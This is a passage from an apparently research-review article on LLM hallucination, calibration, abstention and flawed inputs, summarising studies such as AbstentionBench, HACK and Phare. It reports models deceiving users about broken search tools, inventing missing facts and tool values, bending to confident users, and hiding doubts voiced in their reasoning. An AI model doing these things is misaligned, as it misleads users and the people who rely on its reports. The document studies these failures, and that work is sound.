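Some services don't provide probabilities, so a simpler version uses the share of answers in each group. Suppose eight of ten answers agree and the other two differ from them and from each other. The semantic entropy is −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.1 × ln 0.1), or about 0.64. If the answers split into groups of four, three and three, it is about 1.09. For ten answers, it ranges from 0 when they all match to about 2.30 when they all differ.

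If the question has only one right answer, a high value guarantees errors, because at least six of the ten answers in the 4–3–3 split must be wrong. A low value doesn't guarantee that the most common answer is right, so in the 8–1–1 split at least two answers must be wrong, but all ten could be.

Farquhar and colleagues scored semantic entropy by how often it rated a randomly chosen right answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure, called AUROC, is 50% for a method that does no better than chance and 100% for a perfect one. Semantic entropy averaged 79% across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Entropy calculated from the exact wording, without grouping answers by meaning, averaged 69%. Asking the model whether its own answer was true averaged 70%.

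These results mostly concern missing facts. Some of the question sets come with passages that contain the answers, but Farquhar and colleagues left the passages out because models made too few errors with them. The grouping can also fail. When asked about the launch of BSkyB's digital television service, a model gave 1 October 1998 in some answers and only 1998 in others. The method treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer.

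### Whether agreement is a probability

If a model that has only been pretrained gives the same answer to a question in nine of ten samples, that answer has roughly a 90% chance of being right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four question sets. They found that when the models answered in a word or a sentence, the share of samples giving the most common answer matched that answer's accuracy well.

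Their explanation takes the argument by Kalai and colleagues that pretraining keeps miscalibration small and extends it to the meanings of whole answers. Pretraining can correct miscalibration at that level only if the model can predict, before writing the first word, how likely it is to give each answer.

That condition is plausible for short factual answers but less so when the model reasons step by step, because the answer then depends on steps it hasn't written yet. As the theory predicted, agreement among answers stopped matching accuracy when the model reasoned step by step. The same happened after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, which optimizes something other than predicting text. Chatbots go through post-training and often reason before answering, so nine matching answers out of ten don't imply a 90% chance of being right, though they may still be a better sign than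 five.

Token probabilities need similar caution. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) compares how probable a claim is under a factual and a non-factual condition, so that errors affecting both cancel out. This made the confidence scores much better calibrated. But in languages with less training text, neither this method nor its competitors separated true claims from false ones well, so good calibration was much less useful.

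### Confidence in words and numbers

Users of a chatbot can most easily measure its uncertainty by asking how sure it is. The best models from early 2026 answer this fairly well on multiple-choice questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions and asked for the probability that the chosen option was right. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

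The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Picking options at random and stating 25% each time scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models scored worse than random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, which is what a model would get if it claimed 100% certainty every time and was wrong on 37% of the questions.

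Models' stated confidence matches their accuracy much less closely on open questions. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, asked 12 mostly older models for answers and confidence on open factual questions (SimpleQA), medical exam questions (MedQA) and competition mathematics (AIME). They grouped the answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This calibration error ranged from 49 to 84 percentage points on SimpleQA, but was below 6 points on MedQA for five of the six largest models.

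The MedQA result doesn't necessarily mean that the models judged their medical knowledge well. Average stated confidence can be no higher than accuracy plus calibration error, and this maximum varies far less between question sets than accuracy does.

| Question set | GPT-4o: right | GPT-4o: average confidence, at most | DeepSeek-R1: right | DeepSeek-R1: average confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
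| MedQA | 91% | 95% | 92% | 95% |
| AIME | 12% | 86% | 67% | 84% |
| SimpleQA | 21% | 92% | 30% | 83% |

GPT-4o's true averages on AIME and SimpleQA are probably close to these limits, because its errors there were mostly errors of overconfidence. A model whose stated confidence was always about 90% would look well calibrated on MedQA.

GPT-4o's stated confidence on SimpleQA also barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Wu and colleagues ranked the answers by confidence and averaged the error rate over every possible cut-off, from keeping only the most confident answers to keeping all of them. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, this average would be about the same as the overall error rate. For GPT-4o, the average was 76% and the overall error rate was 79%. DeepSeek-R1's confidence separated right from wrong answers better, with an average of 60% and an overall error rate of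 70%.

How a user asks a question affects how overconfident a model is. When Wu and colleagues asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each, all five models they tested became less overconfident, while accuracy stayed about the same. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evaluations in which wording also had large effects, but no single way of asking was best in every case.

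Developers can also correct a model's confidence numbers afterwards, using questions with known answers to measure how often its answers are correct at 90% confidence, for example. This cut the calibration error of Llama 3.3 70B on SimpleQA from 68 points to 1.5. But the corrected numbers still didn't identify many answers worth trusting. All five corrected models scored close to zero on Wu and colleagues' measure of how useful confidence is for deciding when to answer, and a model that never answered would score zero.

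Other measures can detect uncertainty behind some of this overconfidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities on the same questions. On average, stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by token probabilities. The mismatch was worst when a model was usually wrong and spread its first-token probability over many options, yet still stated high confidence. These cases fit Yona and colleagues' view that the fault lies in how models express uncertainty.

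### Errors that repeat every time

Confident errors are a harder test of the idea that hallucinations come with uncertainty. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) recorded models' answers to questions, then asked each question 15 more times at a temperature of 0.5. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 15 new answers meant the same thing as the original. They tested how well several methods could tell right answers from self-consistent errors and from errors that varied. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions.

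| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 92% | 52% |
| Token probability | 85% | 62% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 80% | 68% |
| Probe on the model's activations | 90% | 74% |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 93% | 80% |

Semantic entropy fell to chance, which follows almost directly from the definition of these errors as ones where the model's answers agree. Token probability and the model's own verdict also got worse, so the model tended to look more certain about these errors by all three measures. The probe, which Tan and colleagues had trained on a different question set, still did clearly better than chance. This suggests that the network retains some information about the error even when the answer never changes.

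Among Qwen models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly with size, while errors that varied became much rarer. The low temperature may inflate the number of self-consistent errors, because it makes every answer more repeatable. But Tan and colleagues used the same temperature for all sizes, so the temperature is unlikely to explain the difference in trend.

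### Errors despite knowledge

A repeated error may mean that the model learned something false, or that it learned the right fact but still produces a wrong answer. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these cases in *HACK* by classifying errors according to both the model's knowledge and its certainty.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
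| Model lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Certainty here means token probabilities or agreement between samples, not wording, so an "informed hedging" error can be an answer that contains no hedge.

Simhi and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They sampled six answers to each question and counted the model as having the knowledge if all six were right and lacking it if all six were wrong. The models had the knowledge for about two-thirds of the TriviaQA questions and about one-third of those from Natural Questions. Only 3% to 5% of questions had a mix of right and wrong answers.

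They then put the questions the models knew into different prompts. Some asked for accuracy, some imitated a hesitant user, and one told a story about a student who only needed to pass a test. The models now got 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7% to 14% of the known Natural Questions. For example, Llama 3.1 had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses. The request for accuracy may not have caused that mistake, because the new prompts also contained one worked example instead of the original three.

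To check the classification, they steered the models' activations towards patterns typical of right answers. Steering adds no facts, so it should correct an error only if the model already knows the answer. It corrected up to 22% of the errors where the model had the knowledge and fewer than 8% where it didn't. This supports the classification, although steering left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

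When models gave wrong answers to questions they could otherwise answer correctly, 9% to 43% of those errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the question set and the measure of certainty. These percentages cover only this type of error, not all hallucinations. On Natural Questions, ordinary-sounding prompts led to errors on at most 11% of the questions a model could otherwise answer correctly. Even if 43% of those errors came with high certainty, they would affect less than 5% of these questions and less than 2% of all questions, while the models lacked the answer to more than 60% of all questions.

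Confident errors could still be common, because the 9–43% range excludes confident guesses about facts the model doesn't know. The experiment also used prompts chosen to provoke errors, so these errors could be more or less common in ordinary use.

Confident errors that appeared with one prompt were more likely to recur with another than an equally large random sample of errors, so they weren't just random noise. Post-training seemed to raise certainty in wrong answers. In the original Mistral model, about 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while in the version tuned to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

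### Recoverable and persistent errors

Simhi and colleagues started from questions a model could answer and looked for prompts that made it fail. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) instead took questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B got wrong and looked for rewordings that would lead the models to answer correctly.

They wrote 30 paraphrases of each question with the help of AI and checked that none contained a hint. They combined the paraphrases with three instructions that asked only for an answer, and with five settings for how the program picks tokens. In a second version of the test, they added the instruction "If uncertain, say: I don't know."

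If any combination produced the right answer, they classed the original error as recoverable and called it a "semantic illusion". If none did, but the model expressed doubt at least once, they classed the error as expressed uncertainty. They classed the remaining errors as persistent, meaning the model was confidently wrong every time. About ten paraphrases gave nearly the same classification as all 30.

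Kim and colleagues also re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving each method only the original question. The table shows how common each class was and how seven of the uncertainty-based methods performed.

| | Persistent | Recoverable | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer-only instructions** | | | |
| Share of errors | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Missed by detectors | 34% | 36% | 23% |
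| Corrected after detection | 4% | 30% | 0% |
| **With "I don't know" instruction added** | | | |
| Share of errors | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed by detectors | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Corrected after detection | 2% | 30% | 0.4% |

The clearest result is that the methods fixed about 30% of the recoverable errors they detected, but almost none of the persistent ones. The methods had no access to the other wordings, and the gap also appeared for methods that don't use paraphrases, so it doesn't seem to result simply from defining persistent errors as those that resist rewording. Methods that supplied outside information did best on persistent errors, but corrected only about 20% of them.

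The detection results are less clear. The seven methods varied so much that a difference of a few points means little. A miss rate also doesn't count false alarms, so a detector that flagged every answer would have a miss rate of zero.

Kim and colleagues conclude that existing methods mostly detect expressed uncertainty, which they don't count as hallucination. Their classification doesn't fully support this, because it puts an error in the expressed-uncertainty class if the model shows doubt in any one of the tested combinations, even if its original answer was confident. Adding the "I don't know" instruction raised that class from 2% to 32% of errors, and nearly all of the increase came from errors where the model had been confident every time before, including in its original answer. So with the instruction added, the detectors were mostly flagging confident falsehoods that the model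 might have withdrawn under another instruction, and detecting those is useful. The conclusion holds better for the version without the instruction, but there the class contained only 2% of errors.

The term "recoverable" also overstates how easily a user could get a right answer. Gemma answered the typical recoverable question correctly on only 17% of paraphrases, and Llama on 13%. A user would need about six to eight rewordings to see one right answer, and would then have to recognize it among the wrong ones.

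Some recoveries may also be luck. The full test tries up to 600 combinations of paraphrase, instruction and setting for each question, and one right answer is enough to count an error as recoverable. A model that guessed a birthday at random each time would have about an 81% chance of hitting the right date at least once in 600 attempts, compared with about 3% in ten. Real answers aren't independent guesses, but one right answer among hundreds is still weak evidence that the model has the fact.

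Kim and colleagues argue that researchers often skip these distinctions. They reviewed 91 papers about text with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and 40% included any factual error. Another 21% meant a mismatch with a source, and 4% meant inconsistency within a response. Fourteen of the papers concluded that models need outside knowledge, but about ten of those hadn't checked whether rewording the question would have been enough. In a survey of 24 first authors, 23 agreed that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

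### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Several of these papers use the word "confabulation", but with different meanings. Farquhar and colleagues use it for a wrong answer that is arbitrary, so the model may answer differently on the next attempt. Kim and colleagues, whose paper shares an author (Yarin Gal) with Farquhar's, use it for a persistent error that no tested rewording corrects.

An answer can count as confabulation under one of the two definitions but not the other. Farquhar and colleagues class the model that alternated between the right and wrong targets of sotorasib as confabulating, but Kim and colleagues would call its wrong answer recoverable. If a model repeats the same false answer however the question is worded, only Kim and colleagues would call that confabulation. Both definitions cover a model that gives a different wrong birthday every time.

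The earlier meaning of "confabulation" is still in use. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, published in April 2026, describes confabulations as arbitrary or inconsistent across repeated answers. A method said to "detect confabulations" may therefore find unstable answers, which are easier to find, or errors that persist however the question is reworded.

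### How much low certainty accounts for

In these experiments, low certainty accompanied many, and often most, of the errors. Even among errors where the model had the right fact, Simhi and colleagues found low certainty in 57% to 91% of cases. Kim and colleagues found that most errors that had looked persistent no longer counted as persistent once one of the instructions allowed "I don't know". Doubt in a single combination was enough to reclassify an error, so this result doesn't mean that the instruction would reliably make a model abstain.

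The share of false answers that uncertainty misses is harder to estimate. The seven detectors tested by Kim and colleagues missed about a third of confident errors, and that figure would change with the threshold for flagging an answer. None of these experiments covered the strongest models of late 2026, and the share for those models probably depends on the task. On Humanity's First Exam, asking each question repeatedly could expose almost all of the leading models' remaining errors. On harder factual questions, the findings of Tan and colleagues suggest that repetition would miss more of them. If larger models make fewer errors that vary between attempts but no fewer that repeat, uncertainty will miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

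Suppose a small model makes 30 errors that vary and 10 that repeat, and a larger one makes 10 of each. The larger model is wrong half as often, but disagreement between its answers would reveal only half of its errors, compared with three-quarters of the small model's. A different model could help detect the repeated errors, because models tend to be confidently wrong about different things. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated a wrong answer every time, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6%.

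## Experiments with false, incomplete or missing input

A flawed question can lead a model to give a false answer even on a subject it usually handles correctly. Experimenters can study this by altering a sound question, for instance by deleting a number or inserting an invented term. If the rest of the question stays the same, any increase in false answers must come from the change. Such experiments are therefore better evidence about causes than measurements of outputs, which show only that errors and uncertainty tend to occur together.

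### Four kinds of faulty input

Some questions rest on a false premise. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" A good reply points out that leopards don't have wings, rather than answering that leopards are faster than most birds.

Other questions are ambiguous or leave out something essential. In another example from the same paper, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has a prescription for 5 mg per kilogram. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned, so even a model with perfect knowledge of veterinary medicine would have to ask for it.

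A file or image may also fail to reach the model. An AI-written essay that Hetzscholdt published lists common causes: a scanned PDF may contain no machine-readable text, a system may cut off a long file, or a link may lead to a login page. The model often gets no error message, only a request to summarize the missing content.

Finally, a user may state a false claim confidently. Adding "I firmly believe that" to a conspiracy theory provides no evidence for it, and the model may have enough information to reject it. The question is whether the model rejects the theory as reliably as it does when the user sounds unsure.

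### Unanswerable and underspecified questions

Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta tested 20 models on AbstentionBench, which combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. The questions involve false premises, missing details, unsolved problems, matters of opinion and facts that changed after the models' training. For mathematics and science, the researchers took problems from standard tests and added a second version of each, deleting everything before the final question. All that remains of a word problem might be "How many apples are left?", with no mention of how many there were.

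Any reply that avoided a direct answer counted as an abstention, including a clarifying question, a correction of the premise or an expression of doubt. A language model graded the replies and agreed with human graders on 88% of a sample.

Qwen2.5 32B, the best model on average, abstained on 71% of the questions where it should have, and GPT-4o abstained on 69%. Results varied widely between question sets. Models did almost perfectly on one set about things nobody can know, such as future events, but almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of medical questions without the patient's details. MediQ is multiple choice, and a list of options may make a model more likely to pick one.

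The remaining 29% for Qwen2.5 isn't a hallucination rate, because a firm answer isn't necessarily false. Some of the questions pose moral dilemmas, for example, where a firm answer is an opinion.

Model size had little effect on how often Llama 3.1 abstained. The model with 8 billion parameters abstained on 66% of the questions, the one with 70 billion on 64% and the one with 405 billion on 68%. The additional facts that a larger model learns apparently don't make it much better at detecting missing information.

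### The effect of reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The table also includes OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that had no matching chat model in the test.

| Model | Right answers to answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (from Llama 3.3 70B) | 81% | 46% |
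| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 (from Qwen2.5 32B) | 80% | 43% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |

The researchers report that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. They mean percentage points, since 24 is the average of the 20-point and 28-point drops in the table. The reasoning models abstained about a third less often than the chat models. Both reasoning models got worse even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training is supposed to help most. In one case, s1.1 made up the missing part of a mathematics problem and then solved it. Shi and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a model that assumed a series had 18 numbers.

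Letting a model reason for longer didn't help either. When the researchers raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 tokens to 4,096, the model solved more problems. But it didn't abstain more often on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems, and it abstained less often on another.

The written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. This resembles Gemma's behaviour with the invented country of Norlandia.

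Reasoning training doesn't always lower abstention this much. The reasoning model o1 abstained as often as Llama 3.3 70B. In Tülu 3, an open series of models with a published version from each stage of post-training, the stage that rewards checkable right answers lowered abstention by only one or two points. Part of the drop for s1.1 may also come from the test itself, because the researchers ended the model's reasoning and inserted "Final Answer:" before its reply, which encourages a definite answer.

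Later models have improved, but not by much. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, lists abstention rates on AbstentionBench of 53% for the reasoning version of GPT-5 and 44% for the older o3. Both are lower than o1's 66% in the table, but OpenAI may have used a different grader or selection of questions. Models also still had trouble with false premises in Stanford HAI's news test of February 2026.

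### A system prompt that describes faulty questions

Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's question) that described when a model should not answer directly. With this prompt, both reasoning models and ordinary ones abstained on more of the unanswerable questions. Precision, the share of abstentions that were warranted, had been close to 100% for most models on most question sets, and it did not fall significantly.

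The result suggests that models have some ability to reason about uncertainty, although the researchers call their inability to do so fundamental and doubt that a prompt can fix it. The prompt contained no information about any particular question. If the models had been unable to tell faulty questions from sound ones, the prompt would have made them abstain indiscriminately, and precision would have dropped.

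However, precision can stay the same even when a model abstains needlessly more often. Suppose a model abstains correctly 60 times and needlessly 4 times, so its precision is 94%. If a prompt raises these numbers to 90 and 6, precision is still 94%, but the model abstains on 50% more sound questions.

The grading may also have missed some needless objections. The grading model's instructions included a label for whether each question called for abstention and a warning that the label could be wrong. A grader given the label "answerable" may be less likely to classify a hedged reply as an abstention.

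### Missing images and broken tools

To test how models handle missing input, OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. The correct response was to say that the image was missing. The older reasoning model o3 answered anyway in 87% of cases, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 did so in 9%.

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for this situation by giving it tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. OpenAI made some of these tasks by removing important content from user requests, and the system card mentions a missing image as an example of the problem, so the test resembled the training. On AbstentionBench, where the faults are more varied, the same model abstained only nine percentage points more often than o3. Learning to report a missing image evidently does little to help a model notice other gaps.

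The improvement on missing images didn't last, according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2. The table shows how often each reasoning model answered a question about a missing image. Only the later report separates strict and lenient output formats, so the test may have changed in other ways too.

| Model | All formats | Strict output format | Lenient output format |
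|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 9% | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 88.8% | 54% |

A strict format instruction, such as "Only output an integer", leaves the model no permitted way to report that the image is missing. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.2's result partly to the model prioritizing the format over abstaining. Other factors must also contribute, because GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 even when the format was lenient. A strict format doesn't always cause the problem, since it made no difference to GPT-5.1.

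In conversations that resembled ordinary use, automatic monitoring of the models' reasoning found deception in 1.6% of GPT-5.2's conversations and 7.7% of GPT-5.1's. OpenAI's definition of deception includes invented facts and citations, false reports about tools, and answers more confident than the reasoning behind them. A model can therefore deceive less often overall while getting much worse at handling one kind of missing input.

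OpenAI has also tested what models do when a search tool fails. In tests with a broken browsing tool, OpenAI classified 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, 11% of GPT-5's and about 9% of those from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simpler test in which a question requires a search but the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. This ratio doesn't show how often either model failed. OpenAI ran this test without the standard instructions that its products use to prevent such behaviour, so ChatGPT users may encounter it less often.

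### Invented details in medical cases

An invented term in an otherwise normal text may be harder for a model to notice than missing input. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested models on 300 simulated clinical cases that physicians had checked, each containing one invented laboratory test, sign or medical condition. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail, for instance by interpreting the test result.

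The six models' hallucination rates, meaning the share of invented details they elaborated on, ranged from 50% to 82%. The researchers then added a caution to the prompt, which HealthDay describes as a one-line reminder that the information provided might be inaccurate. The average rate fell from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate fell from 53% to 23%.

Changing the temperature made no significant difference. One would expect this if the models' most probable continuation treats "serum neurostatin" as a real test, because a lower temperature would then only make the same mistake more repeatable.

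The caution did not identify the invented detail, so the models must have had some ability to recognize it as invented, or at least as unfamiliar. However, every case contained an invented detail, so a model that dismissed any unusual term would have done well in this experiment, even if it also dismissed rare medical tests that do exist. The experiment therefore can't show how many needless objections the caution causes, which a doctor who orders rare tests would need to know.

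Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, used a similar method to test five models on 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which name something that doesn't exist. They point out that a simple hallucination rate counts all unsupported statements equally, although a made-up citation and a made-up treatment protocol would affect a clinician's actions very differently. The rates that Omar and colleagues report have the same limitation, because a model that briefly mentions a fictitious test does less harm than one that bases a treatment on it.

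### Confident users and short answers

How a false claim is presented can also affect whether a model accepts it. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes a study that tested models on false medical claims from online discussions, simulated cases, and real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added. The models accepted the claims more readily when they appeared in authoritative clinical prose.

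Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) at the AI-testing company Giskard tested the effect of the user's tone more directly in *Phare*. They presented 17 models with false or controversial claims about subjects such as alternative medicine, conspiracy theories and fictional diseases, in English, French and Spanish. They worded the claims with three levels of confidence. An unsure user asked whether the claim could be true, a confident one added that many people seemed to agree with it, and a very confident one began with words such as "I firmly believe that". A model passed if it rejected the claim or expressed uncertainty, as judged by a majority vote of three language models.

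In 10 of the 17 models, a confident tone significantly reduced the share of claims that the model challenged, by up to 15%. These models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large. The effect was not significant in the other seven, which included all three Claude models tested. Each model answered only about 580 of these prompts, so the test could have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

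This effect is hard to attribute to missing knowledge. If a model rejects a claim from an unsure user but accepts it from a confident one, it had enough information to reject the claim both times. The user's confidence seems to affect whether the model uses what it knows. Simhi and colleagues found something similar in models that answered questions correctly in one prompt and then incorrectly in another.

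Le Jeune and colleagues also tested requests for short answers. They wrote questions that treated stories from satirical websites as true. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. In an example of a bad answer, the model replied that it was Italy and described a secret agreement between Emmanuel Macron and Giorgia Meloni. The researchers compared neutral system prompts with ones such as "Answer the question briefly". Asking for brevity made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%.

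One suggested explanation is that a short answer leaves too little room for the nuance or justification needed to reject a false claim. That may be part of the reason, but a rejection can be as short as "That story is satire." A model may also treat a request for brevity as a request for a direct answer. Similarly, a strict output format led GPT-5.2 to answer questions about missing images.

The third test involved tools, which are programs that a model can operate by filling in values. When the user left out a value that the tool needed, models tended to invent one. Leaving out a needed value hurt accuracy more than any other change the researchers made to the requests. Models can also invent a value when they have to convert what the user wrote. In one example, a user wants Argentinian restaurants within 2.8 kilometres of Kumbo, a town in Cameroon, but the tool requires coordinates. The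 coordinates in the sample answer are about 260 kilometres from the town. Such an error is easy to miss because the user may see only the restaurants.

These results come from models released before mid-2025, and the researchers left out reasoning models. The effect of tone may have weakened since then. In Queen and Zou's tests, newer models seldom backed down from correct answers, although they still tailored their praise to the user.

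### Prompts that check the input

Different kinds of faulty input may call for different prompts. For each kind, the table gives a possible wording and the experiment in this section that comes closest to testing it.

| Problem | Possible wording | Closest test | Needless objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | "List what my question assumes and check each assumption before you answer." | The caution of Omar and colleagues cut elaboration from 66% to 44% | Not measured |
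| Missing detail | "If the answer depends on something I haven't told you, ask me first." | The system prompt of Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention | No significant loss of precision |
| Missing file | "Before you start, name each file you received and copy its last line." | None | Unknown |
| Confident tone | "Could it be true that …?" in place of "I firmly believe that …" | Le Jeune and colleagues found more false claims challenged in 10 of 17 models | Not measured for true claims |

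Only the last row closely matches what the researchers tested. A general warning that information may be wrong is different from an instruction to list assumptions. The list could work better because it makes the model write the false premise as a separate claim. The model could also fail as the reasoning models did, by expressing doubt in the list and then giving a definite answer, but the user could still spot the false assumption in the list.

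Telling a model to ask for missing information may make it ask questions the user finds unnecessary. OpenAI's health tests illustrate this trade-off, although they compare models and not prompts. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 asked for context much less often than GPT-5.2. Its answers were more precise when the user had already given enough information, but it did worse when information might be missing. The overall scores were almost the same, 62.6% for GPT-5.4 and 63.3% for GPT-5.2.

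A user can avoid unnecessary questions by telling the model to ask only when the answer matters. According to OpenAI's product page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model is supposed to do this by default, filling in routine gaps from context and asking when the answer could change the outcome. With other models, a user could add "Ask only if my reply would change your answer." For the dog's prescription, the model should then ask about her weight but not her name.

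Asking a model to confirm what it received by quoting the last line doesn't guarantee an accurate reply, since a model that invents a summary can also invent a last line. But the user can compare one line with the original in a few seconds, while checking a summary means reading the document. The comparison also shows whether the system cut off the end of the file. For an image, the user could ask for a description of something the question doesn't mention, such as the labels on a chart's axes.

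If the output has to follow a strict format, the format should include a way to report a problem. The prompt "Output only an integer, or NO IMAGE if you can't see a chart" would remove the conflict that OpenAI identified in GPT-5.2. It gives the model permission to say "I don't know" in one specific case. OpenAI's comparison of strict and lenient formats suggests that this could help, but OpenAI didn't test such a wording.

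Neutral phrasing is the easiest of these measures to apply because it adds no instruction or extra step. Dropping requests for brevity also makes sense when a question might contain a mistake, though the answer will be longer.

Needless objections matter more when few of a user's questions are faulty. Suppose a prompt makes a model object to 70% of faulty questions and 5% of sound ones. On a test with equal numbers of both, 93% of its objections would be warranted. But if only 50 of a user's 1,000 questions are faulty, the model would raise about 35 warranted objections and 48 needless ones. Someone who asks mostly sound questions may want to use such a prompt only for questions that contain unfamiliar terms, second-hand claims or attached files.

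## Trials of instructions on when to answer and when to abstain

The simplest instruction against hallucination is to tell the model that it may say "I don't know". Anthropic lists this first in a guide to reducing hallucinations and claims, without giving figures, that it can "drastically reduce false information". In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to analyse a report on buying a company, and adds that Claude should say so if it is unsure or the report lacks the necessary information. Researchers have since measured the effect, which varies greatly between models.

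### Permission to say "I don't know"

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three models on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many of them about little-known subjects. One prompt contained only the question. Another told the model to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know, and then to give its best guess anyway. The researchers counted the "I don't know" responses as abstentions and used the guesses to check whether the model would have been right. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

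| Model | Prompt | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Right answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 97% | 53.3% | 45 |
| GPT-5 mini | With permission | 29% | 22.0% | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 99.9% | 44.4% | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | With permission | 70.4% | 32.5% | 48 |
| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 96.3% | 68.3% | 31 |
| Llama 3 8B | With permission | 0.2% | 12.1% | Under 1 |

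Gemini benefited most clearly. Its wrong answers fell from 44 to 23 per 100 questions, and its right answers fell by only eight. GPT-5 mini's wrong answers fell from 52 to 6, but it also lost half of its right answers. Llama answered only about 30 of the 14,267 questions, so the instruction was useless for that model.

The request for a best guess may have contributed to the low coverage. A model that can say "I don't know" and then still give an answer loses little by abstaining, and it might abstain less if it had to stop after saying "I don't know". An advantage for users is that they still see the guess, with a warning.

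Models can also be poor at choosing which questions to skip. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports tests in which models answered questions in one phase and could abstain in another. GPT-4o abstained on 85% of the SimpleQA questions it had got wrong, but also on 65% of those it had got right. Gemma 4 31B abstained on 17% of the questions it had got wrong and 14% of those it had got right, which is barely better than skipping questions at random.

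### Stating how sure the model must be

Telling a model that it may abstain does not specify how sure it should be before it answers. A user can set this threshold by deciding how bad a wrong answer would be.

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *L*, the confidence threshold is *L*/(1 + *L*), or 75% for a penalty of 3 points. If abstaining also earns *A* points, an answer must earn more than *A* on average to be worth giving. Its probability of being right, *p*, must then satisfy

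p > (L + A)/(1 + L)

A prompt with a penalty of 3 points and no reward for abstaining could read:

> Answer the question below. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 points and "I don't know" earns 0. Answer only if you are more than 75% sure.

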